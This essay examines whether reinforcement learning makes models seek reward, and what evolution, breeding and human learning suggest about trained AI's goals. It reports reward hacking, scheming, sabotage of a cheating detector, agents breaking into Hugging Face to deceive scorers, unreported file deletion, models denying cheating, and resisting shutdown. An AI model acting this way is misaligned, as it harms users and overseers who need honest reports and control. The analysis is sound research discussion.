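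In this respect a dog is like the model in Ringer's story. The biscuit goes to its stomach, while a chemical signal reaches its synapses and strengthens whatever was recently active. Even the pleasure of eating seems partly separate from that signal. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine left still licked their lips at the taste of sugar but no longer sought out food.

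However, a real dog also sees, smells and remembers the biscuit, and can act to get another. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this kind of behaviour by training rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then making the pellets unpleasant by following them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats next had the lever, they pressed it less, even though no pellets came out, so pressing had never led to a bad pellet. They must have been using what they knew about the outcome. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing out of habit.

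The contrast with a rewarded dog therefore holds only for a system that can't detect or think about its reward. The network that Jane Wang and colleagues trained on slot machines received its most recent reward as input, and it used it to choose actions even after they froze its weights. Language models don't usually receive their scores as input during training, but their input may show whether a program passes its tests, and pretraining has taught them what reward is.

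Some of the confusion comes from using "reward" in two senses. In 2026 slides on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx separates the requirement that it provide signals for learning from the requirement that it be something a person tries to achieve. Dopamine is a good candidate for the first, but few people would say it is what they are trying to achieve.

### Turner's case against reward as a goal

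Alex Turner, whose doctoral thesis was on the theory of reinforcement learning, had made a more detailed version of Ringer's argument earlier in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that would reliably choose the reward over the task if it could have only one. A person like this would give up the pizza for the brain signal that pizza produces. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such systems, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

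Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has just recognised rubbish, picked it up and found the bin, so the training updates strengthen the computations behind those actions. They don't strengthen computations about the button unless the robot was already taking the button into account. Later the robot may become clever enough to realise that it could press the button itself. But it could also foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, which gives it a reason not to press the button if it cares about clearing rubbish.

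Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Turner also cites evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

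Theorists have proved that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the learner tries everything. A person who has never taken cocaine hasn't had the experience that would make them want it, so they can avoid it.

The claim covers policy-gradient methods, such as the PPO algorithm used on language models, but not programs that search ahead for the moves with the highest predicted score, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Even among policy-gradient methods, the claim doesn't always hold. Wang and colleagues used such a method to train a network that tracked reward from one game to the next. Whether a system comes to seek reward depends on what it can observe and what its training tasks require.

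After many readers took cheating by language models as evidence against Turner's view, Turner clarified that "reward hacking" has two meanings. In one, a model finds an unintended way to do the task, such as writing the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem. In the other, the model pursues the score itself, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner thinks nearly all known cases are of the first kind. In a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, models that had learned to exploit a series of increasingly serious loopholes rewrote their own reward in well under 1% of trials.

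Turner has since withdrawn one part of the argument. In 2022, Turner assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so it would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning starts. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself.

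### Predicting motives from what training favours

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, use selection to predict which motives a network will have. Their behavioral selection model describes a network as a collection of patterns that each influence its behaviour in some situations. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To judge how likely a motive is, they ask what a network with that motive would do in training and whether that behaviour would strengthen the motive.

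Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motive that do well on this test. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to being selected, such as a high reward. A schemer has some other long-term goal and performs well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. The third kind is a mix of narrower motives, such as passing tests in programming and pleasing the user in conversation, which together earn a high score.

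Seeking reward is thus only one way of seeking fitness, and the exact target matters. A model might care about the total reward for an attempt, or about the return, which is the quantity that many methods use to strengthen a single action:

return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after that, and so on

Here γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1.1 two steps from now is worth 0.81 × 1.1 ≈ 0.89. A model whose goal is to maximize return would take a reward of 1 now, while one whose goal is to maximize total reward would wait for the 1.1. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two behave identically, so training can't favour either.

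A model could also aim to influence what the AI does once it is deployed, even if that means getting less reward. To distinguish this aim from reward-seeking, Redwood Research suggests that developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A model that seeks only immediate reward should accept, revealing its aim. One that seeks to be deployed should refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it. If developers then train away every model that accepts, they may be left with models that seek influence and are harder to detect.

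The approach also explains why training with a faulty reward may remove good intentions. If some of the tests for a program are wrong, a model that does what the user wants will score lower than one that does whatever passes the tests. Fitness isn't the only factor. Pretraining makes some motives much easier to reach than others, and simple or quick ways of choosing actions may have an advantage. A schemer, which performs well now to serve a distant goal, also needs extra reasoning to connect the two. Redwood Research notes that this reasoning might fade if it never makes a difference during training.

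### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument from selection, which Joe Carlsmith examined in a 2023 report on scheming, is based on how many goals are compatible with a perfect training score. Almost any long-term goal gives a capable model a reason to score well in training, because this helps it get into a position to pursue the goal. So a huge number of goals fit, and only a few of them are what the developers intended. If training picks more or less at random among the goals that fit, it will probably pick one the developers didn't intend.

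Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise, since most of the functions that fit a set of training images fail on new images. We therefore can't draw conclusions from a count of possibilities without knowing how likely training is to reach each one.

Evan Hubinger, who has used such arguments, replied that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. The choice matters a lot in the nuts and milk example, where counting rules gave even odds and counting weight settings gave odds of 12 to 1. Counting weight settings is the better method, and it does favour simple goals. But nobody knows how to sort the weight settings of a large language model by goal, so this version of the argument has no numbers. It leaves open whether, for a model trained on human writing, "do what the user asks" is simpler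 than a long-term goal plus a plan for hiding it.

Even a correct count would leave out the path training takes. Turner imagines a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not about wolves. Wolves with sniper rifles would catch more prey, so the gunsmith predicts that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. The rifles would help, but no series of small mutations leads to them. Gradient descent also moves in small steps from existing weights, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions the model actually takes. If a game has a bug that awards a million points for 300 exact moves in a row, a player that never happens to make those moves will never learn to exploit it.

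This objection weakens any prediction based only on which models would score best. A better prediction requires knowing which goals training could produce, and that depends on what the model was like before it was trained with reward. Pretraining mostly determines this for a language model, which is one reason to expect its motives to resemble ones that people write about.

### What the agent in CoinRun learned

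The five views lead to different expectations.

| View | What a trained model should do in a new situation |
|---|---|
| Reward as a biscuit | Look for reward wherever it can get it |
| Ringer | Repeat whatever scored well in training, with or without a goal behind it |
| Turner | Act on the habits and aims that were active when it scored well |
| Behavioral selection | Follow motives that would have scored highest in training, if training could easily reach them |
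| Counting | Follow some goal that fits the training data, probably not the intended one |

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and wins by avoiding obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It was still good at jumping and dodging, but used those skills for the wrong purpose. This is inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

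*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The agents in the 2021 study may have been slightly attracted to the coin, since they missed it less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

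More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it in the rest of the level too. Modest variation was enough to teach them to go to the coin rather than go right.

The result counts against the idea that an agent must come to want whatever its designers reward. It fits the other four views but supports them only weakly. "Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, so selection arguments show only that either could result. Simplicity might explain why the agent ended up with "go right", because it can follow that rule without recognising a coin. Nor does the result favour selection over learning, since learning can produce the same kind of behaviour. A dog that always finds its biscuit under the left-hand cup may keep going to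 that cup after its owner moves the biscuit.

### When cheating spread to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that better distinguishes the views. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop early with a signal that means "success". They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew allowed these tricks, and it learned to cheat.

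When the model's cheating rose sharply, it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It hid its aims and cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

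They also repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheating were essentially the same, so neither can explain the difference. The added line changed the meaning of the cheating, from something the model had reason to regard as wrong to something it had been told was acceptable. Without the line, the model seems to have generalised from cheating to being the kind of system that does wrong things.

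Turner's view fits this best, because it holds that reward strengthens whatever led to an action as well as the action itself. The behavioral selection model can also explain it, because the new prompt let a model that follows instructions earn full reward, so training no longer worked against the motive to follow them. The biscuit view does worse, since helping fictional criminals earned the model no reward. Counting arguments are right that the model might acquire a bad goal, but they don't explain why one sentence in a prompt made so much difference. The breeding analogy, taken literally, has the same problem, because a breeder who looks only at which dogs sit would treat the two groups of dogs alike.

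The documents about cheating made the experiment somewhat artificial, and several tests used invented situations. Even so, the prompt's effect is hard to explain without considering how a model interprets what it is doing. Children learn in a similar way when they distinguish lying from acting in a play.

### The motives of agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' written reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents had already found a way to work out the test's answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Most wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that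 they could deceive the program. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra admits to having expected that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Helping other agents was one of the reasons for 21. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

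This is what we would expect from training that rewards passing scores. The agents were taking a test, and they kept looking for a way to pass even though many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. This behavior fits fitness-seeking, but also a habit that reward had strengthened earlier, much as a trained dog may keep sitting when it no longer gets biscuits. The agents tried hard to disguise their recorded actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. This difference suggests that selection affected what the agents cared about. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and the investigators suggest that agents may have learned from this that scorers don't look at it.

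The help the agents gave each other is harder to explain as reward-seeking. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and Cotra notes that agents often helped without any benefit to their own work. Some gave up little, because they already believed they couldn't pass. But an agent seeking only the reward for its own attempt would have no reason to help. Ordinary policy-gradient training wouldn't strengthen such help either, since the better score would go to another agent's attempt. Training could have strengthened it if agents shared a reward, or the habit might come from human writing about teamwork. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training from May. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, so we can't choose between these explanations.

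The incident is also the hardest case so far for Turner's distinction. Trying to deceive or tamper with a scorer is much closer to pursuing the score itself than writing expected results into a program. But Turner's definition requires a system to prefer getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and an agent with an impossible task doesn't have that choice. A fairer test would give such agents a task they can complete and an easy way to score higher by leaving it undone.

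## Does human evolution show that trained AI will have the wrong goals?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had picked up a habit of deceiving scorers, which their developers never intended. Some researchers expect worse from more capable systems, because they think selecting a mind for its results rarely gives it the goal behind the selection. Their main evidence is our own species:

1. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on copies of one's genes, through one's own offspring and those of relatives.
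2. Humans came to want other things. The stock example is contraception, which lets people enjoy sex without having children.
3. Gradient descent also selects for results, without specifying what a system should want.
4. A trained AI will therefore want something other than what its training rewarded.

A single case like human evolution can show that trained AI could have the wrong goals, but it can show that this is likely only if evolution resembles AI training in the ways that matter. Most objections are that evolution differs from training in one of these ways.

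### How the argument developed

In his 2007 essay "Thou Art Godshatter", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why evolution gave people so many separate drives when a single wish to spread their genes would seem more efficient. Part of the answer is that nobody had the idea of natural selection until the nineteenth century, so no earlier brain could have aimed to spread its genes.

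Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied the comparison to machine learning in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They considered networks that, like people, search for ways to reach a goal of their own. They imagined a baby whose only goal is to spread its gene variants. When it stubs its toe, it has to work out how the injury will affect its descendants, though it has never seen a gene. A baby that dislikes pain gets most of the benefit with far less thought. Training might likewise favour a goal that is easy to compute over the intended one. They presented this as a risk and discussed what would make it more or less likely.

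By 2022, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, were treating it as the expected outcome. Yudkowsky wrote that even a very exact and simple loss function doesn't produce a mind that pursues it. Soares pointed out that when our ancestors became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start eating and mating for its sake. (Soares also expects AI abilities to jump suddenly, in what he calls the sharp left turn. That is a separate claim, which Quintin Pope disputes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.)

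The best-known version of this argument is in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives the example of sucralose. A taste for sweetness once led people to high-energy food, but people later invented sucralose, which is sweet and provides almost no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave junk food as another example. He said that a small mismatch between what people pursued and what kept them healthy "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

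The book doesn't rely on evolution alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that many of the surprises in an AI's goals will stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. A different goal isn't necessarily dangerous, and Soares discusses separately why it might be in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He thinks a future run by an AI that valued goodness only as much as people value fitness would not be very good, because slightly different goals can have very different outcomes when something powerful pursues them to the limit. For example, most parents would still love their children if the children moved into computers and no longer had genomes.

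### Genes are not weights

Evolution could influence what people learn to want only indirectly, through the genome. Pope argues that this explains why people don't pursue fitness, so there is no need to assume that trained minds generally tend to acquire the wrong goals. The equivalent in AI would be to choose the code and the reward, train a network from random weights without looking at it, and keep only the code for the next attempt. Few engineers would expect that to produce a precise goal. Actual training differs because gradient descent adjusts the weights directly.

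Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that looking friendly and honest helped our ancestors, but the genome was too small to specify every situation in which faking it was safe. Genes that made people really friendly were a simpler solution. A model trained by gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could behave in a friendly way without being friendly. The supplement adds that a model can learn to imitate kind people without becoming kind, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

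This is a good reason not to assume that training will repeat the fortunate parts of human evolution. But it also weakens the original argument. If human values depended so much on having a tiny genome, people are a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce, whether good or bad. Even if a model has room for a guide to faking, training may not produce one. Whether it does depends partly, as with the counting argument, on which motive is simpler for a model trained on human writing, and nobody knows which one is.

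### Nobody was checking the results

AI developers can watch what their models do and correct them, whereas evolution had no way to detect contraception and adjust for it. The philosopher William MacAskill made this point against the book in 2025. Developers can test a model in thousands of staged situations, including ones designed to bring out its worst behaviour, and study its internal workings. If they find that it sometimes deletes other people's files, they can add examples of the right behaviour and retrain it within days. In CoinRun, for example, more varied training fixed much of the problem.

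The CoinRun researchers knew what to vary, though. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst problems to appear only when an AI has options that no test can offer. We can't find out how someone would behave as ruler of the world by telling them they are, because they won't believe it. Other problems might appear only after an AI has thought about its own goals for a long time, or has built another AI. Repeated checking also has the side effect of keeping models that behave well only when they expect a check, because those models pass.

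Developers are clearly better placed to instil the goals they intend than evolution, which has no foresight. How much better depends on how well an AI's behaviour when it has little power predicts its behaviour when it has a great deal. Human evolution provides almost no evidence about that, because nobody was testing early humans and correcting them.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala rejects the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines breeding moths for pale wings. How pale a moth looks depends mostly on one gene. Each moth has two copies of this gene, and each copy is either the light or the dark variant. He lets a moth breed if it looks pale enough.

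| Moth's two copies | Number of moths | Number allowed to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Both light | 36 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Both dark | 16 | 8 |

The population starts with 120 copies of the light variant and 80 of the dark. Of the light copies, 108 (90%) are in moths that breed, compared with 52 (65%) of the dark copies. The light variant is therefore fitter by a ratio of 90 to 65, and its share rises from 60% to 67.5% in the next generation. But the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

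In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Pale moths did best in England until soot darkened the trees. Dark moths then did best until the air became cleaner and pale moths regained the advantage. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks, they can shade their neighbours and take over, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

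Because a developer can keep the same standard throughout training, Sotala expects AIs to stick to what training selected for more reliably than people have stuck to what evolution selected for. He also thinks people have done so fairly well. They still have the many desires evolution gave them, including those for sex, for children and for looking after children. Long before contraception, people limited the size of their families by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have larger ones. On this view, modern couples with one child are weighing the same things as their ancestors did, in different circumstances.

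One reader replied under the post that a species in a changing climate is under selection for "long fur if it is cold, short fur if it is hot" just as much as for either length. In general, selection favours anything that would have produced the same results in past conditions. A fixed standard doesn't remove this ambiguity, since the reward in CoinRun never changed and the agent still learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

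Another reader argued that the drive to breathe more or less fixes what a person does, but that old drives like curiosity, altruism and the fear of death can suddenly lead to behaviour nobody has seen before, such as the eradication of smallpox. An AI could likewise keep the drives it had in training but act on them in unrecognisable ways. Sotala answered that people from the distant past wouldn't understand vaccines but would understand wanting to be rid of a disease, and might celebrate the doctors as heroes.

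Sotala eventually separated two versions of the argument. He accepts the weak one, that a trained system may behave differently in new conditions by an unknown amount, but rejects the strong one, that human history shows this difference will be catastrophic by default. The evidence supports his rejection of the strong version. Sweeteners and contraception show that evolved drives can stop producing the results they were selected for, which is enough to support the weak version. But the human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion, so people have so far done extremely well on the measure that evolution supposedly trained them for. Falling birth rates may change that, but it is too early to say.

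### Knowing the target without wanting it

Evolution couldn't have given early humans a motive to pursue inclusive genetic fitness, even if that motive had been useful, because they had no concept of it. The biologist William Hamilton only worked out the idea in 1964. After pretraining, a language model can already explain what its developers would like it to do, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen a motive to do what they intended.

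Soares replies that understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. As a test, he asks whether readers would agree to die if something used their atoms to spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would gladly accept, but most people who understand the offer are horrified.

This reply is less convincing than it looks, because only two or three generations have passed since 1964. Selection has had almost no time to act on minds that understand fitness, so human evolution can't show what happens when a system that already knows the intended goal is trained for a long time. But language models also know about scoring, and training could attach their motives to the score instead of the intended goal. The agents at Hugging Face spent much of their effort trying to understand how the scorer worked.

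Some critics also say that evolution doesn't want anything, so people can't have betrayed it. Soares agrees, but he suggests that an AI could be as indifferent to its makers as people are to evolution. His warning about an AI's attitude is fair, but people, unlike evolution, can state what they want and retrain a system that ignores it.

### Foxes, pugs and tigers

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. A breeder picks the trait, watches the animals and can stop or change direction. Christiano thinks that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably do so, at least within the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the breeding programme carefully, the programme might not break down until their abilities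 were far beyond ours.

In a long experiment in Siberia, selecting for friendly behaviour produced animals that seem to like people. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, choosing only the tamest in each generation. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that by the tenth generation 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, meaning they sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and to 70% to 80% after about 40 years.

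The foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, which nobody had selected for. (Later researchers found that some of these traits were already present in farmed foxes before the experiment began.) Side effects can be much worse. People bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs struggle to breathe. Pug owners can hear that problem, but other traits are harder to detect. Tigers look bright orange to us, but they mostly had to hide from deer and similar prey, and deer can't easily tell orange from green, so they are unlikely to notice that a tiger is the wrong color. Developers may similarly fail to notice some of the traits that their training produces.

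Breeding also makes a smaller change than AI training does. A breeder starts with a mammal whose needs and emotions people know well, and can't change it very much in a few generations. But a breeder has to wait for a suitable animal to be born, while developers can specify the output they want in millions of separate cases. Gradient descent therefore gives developers finer control over what they check, though none over what they don't think of.

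Dogs and foxes have never had the chance to take over from their owners, so we can't learn from breeding what a well-bred animal would do with that much power. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that deliberate human selection of AIs resembles domestication, and that even ruthless competition between companies needn't favour selfish AIs. But they agree with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision, because natural selection would then apply to them literally.

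### Values learned in a lifetime

People learn to want ice cream rather than inheriting the desire. When a child tastes it, the brain's reward circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and the child learns to want more. Human values could therefore be a better guide to AI if we compare training with this learning and treat evolution as the process that produced the reward circuits.

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated both evolution and learning in 1991. Their artificial creatures lived in a small world with food, obstacles and carnivores. Each had one network that chose its actions and another that evaluated whether its situation was improving. The environment supplied no reward, so the creature learned by adjusting the action network to get better evaluations. Its genes fixed the evaluating network for life. A creature with a poor evaluating network would learn to run towards carnivores.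 Selection removed such creatures, and populations that could both learn and evolve tended to survive longest.

In 2022, Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which draws a hopeful lesson from human learning. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. A toddler who enjoys juice may first learn to grab a cup within reach, and later to look for juice in the kitchen. Over time a person acquires many shards, such as those for friends, food and family, which compete or combine when the person plans. A shard can also lead a person to avoid changes that would weaken it, just as Turner's robot had a reason not to press its own reward button.

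Pope and Turner are hopeful because the genome can specify so little. It can't encode "my sister" or even "family", because each brain forms its own concepts, in neurons whose roles nobody could predict at birth. Yet most people come to care about their families. Pope and Turner conclude that fairly crude rewards, combined with the right experience, can produce values about real people and things, and that researchers could learn how to do this on purpose. They also think an AI wouldn't need a single perfect goal, because if concern for people were one of its strong values, it would have a reason to preserve that concern as it became more capable.

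Steven Byrnes also thinks a lifetime of learning is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, but he finds the comparison worrying. In his account, older parts of the brain such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards, while the cortex and several other regions learn from scratch. Evolution produced the circuits behind compassion, guilt and the wish for approval. In an AI that learned as a brain does, programmers would have to write these circuits, and nobody knows how they work. Byrnes points to people with psychopathy, who can grow up in ordinary families and understand other people's feelings, yet care little about them. Good experience doesn't seem to be enough if the inborn circuits are different.

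Even competent designers could be surprised by how their creations behave. Byrnes imagines an engineer who designs humans to spread their genes on the African savannah 100,000 years ago. For sensible reasons, she gives them pleasure in sweet food when they are hungry, pain from injuries and an urge to explore. She then leaves them alone, and they invent cola, explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Each choice follows from her design, but she would have had trouble predicting any of them.

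Byrnes and shard theory differ mainly over how much the details of the reward circuits matter. Evolutionary psychologists tend to think humans have many specialised drives, such as those for choosing food, avoiding predators and finding mates. If they are right, human rewards are less crude than Pope and Turner suppose, and Byrnes's warning is more serious because designers would have more to get right.

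Today's language models fit neither account exactly, because pretraining comes before any reward. Byrnes is mostly concerned with future systems that get much more of their behaviour from reward, but his warning applies more strongly to language models as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training. Developers can change a model's reward function if it produces bad behaviour, an option parents don't have with a child who turns out to enjoy bullying.

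### Predictions about new situations

Suppose a company trains an assistant to write programs that pass users' tests. It then lets the assistant run a software department alone for a year and write the tests itself. Each comparison suggests a different prediction about what the assistant will do.

| Comparison | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Natural selection, according to Yudkowsky and Soares | It pursues something that used to go along with passing tests, and finds a new way to get it that no longer helps the users |
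| Natural selection, according to Sotala | It mostly goes on pursuing what training selected for |
| Selective breeding | It stays helpful in the respects that developers checked, and may surprise them in others |
| Shard theory | It acts on several values that it learned in training, and tries to preserve them |
| Learning from inborn rewards, according to Byrnes | It pursues whatever its reward taught it to want, in ways its designers didn't foresee |

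Nearly all of these comparisons allow for some surprises, so we can't tell which one is right from a single strange thing a model does. They differ on how large the surprises will be and whether developers can prevent them.

### What cheating rates tell us

Results from 2026 show that developers have a lot of influence over how models behave but use it with very uneven success. In December the security company Gray Swan published figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

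| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Developers trained all of these models with some form of gradient descent, so the method alone doesn't determine how a model behaves. Differences in data, rewards and checking presumably account for much of the range, although Gray Swan compared finished models and didn't isolate any one cause. This variation fits a comparison with selective breeding better than the idea that no one can control the results of selection.

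Other tests gave less reassuring results. In July, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported an experiment by the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 hacking challenges. Each model tried every challenge under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating, and four cheated more under some warnings than without them. The type of cheating also changed, with models searching the web for solutions less and probing the testing system more. The experiment varied the models' instructions, not their training, but the result resembles the worry about breeding because pressure on one visible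 fault moved some of the problem elsewhere.

The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most denied it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described another British evaluation, in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online. Models from those companies had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. Improvement may explain some of the difference, because Gray Swan's figures include models released in November. But the tests also measure different things, so a low rate in one is weak evidence about results in another.

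In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports an argument for taking even minor cheating seriously. The warning is reasonable, and the spread of misconduct in Anthropic's 2025 training experiment supports it. Still, a high cheating rate doesn't prove that a model has a bad goal. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have had the goal of getting the space regardless of the harm, or it may have failed to check who was using the file. Both would be problems for the developers, but they would need different remedies.

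A low rate is even harder to interpret. A model might avoid cheating because it cares about doing the task properly, because training gave it a habit of following rules, or because it suspects that someone is watching. Its rate would be close to zero in all three cases. An observer of early humans would have had the same difficulty. People ate ripe fruit, had sex and raised children, as they would have done whether they wanted to spread their genes or just liked sweetness, sex and children. Watching them would not have shown which, so the observer would have had to offer them a calorie-free sweetener or a contraceptive. The equivalent test for an AI is the choice between task and score suggested for the Hugging Face agents, with the added condition that the model has no reason to think anyone will check.

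## Do these comparisons predict how fast AI abilities will grow?

Some researchers also use human evolution to predict how quickly AI will improve. In the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, its genes have changed only slightly, while its abilities have gone from making stone tools to building spacecraft. If training a network is like evolving a species, AI abilities might also jump too quickly for developers to adjust the training meant to keep AI safe.

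### The sharp left turn

Soares named this leap the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects that some AI will begin to do well in situations far outside its training, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Progress in the animal kingdom on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo carried rose sharply after humans appeared.

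Soares thinks an AI's good behaviour would not keep up with its abilities. He argues that a mind can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because its mistakes show up whatever it is trying to do, but that nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers intended. An AI that let its operators switch it off in every test might therefore resist shutdown once it had new knowledge and options. His argument also covers AIs that don't redesign themselves, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

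### The bottleneck that culture removed

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published in 2023, Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI training doesn't share:

1. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection changes the genes it passes on only very slowly.
2. Human culture lets the young inherit part of what their elders learned.
3. Brains learn far faster than species evolve. A brain that changes twice a second makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.
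4. Human abilities therefore shot up once culture could accumulate, even though brains had been improving gradually.
5. AI training has no similar store of wasted learning to release. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, and each update builds on the last.

The figure of 100,000 is very rough because it depends on counting one change in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. But the argument only depends on the gap between the two speeds being large, which is hard to dispute.

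Developers do throw away some of what earlier models learned, since they usually start a new model from random weights. Pope replies that each leading model is trained with far more computation than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. Reusing their training would help, but it wouldn't make progress 100,000 times faster.

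A larger loss happens after release, because most of what a model learns in a session never reaches its weights. In October 2025 Google said it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 60 times as many as the K2-Horizon pretraining run used. Much of that text must be repetitive, but some of it contains corrections and results that aren't in any training set. So step 5 is too strong, because AI does have a bottleneck of this kind, though it seems to be vastly smaller than the one that culture removed.

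### What culture needs besides transmission

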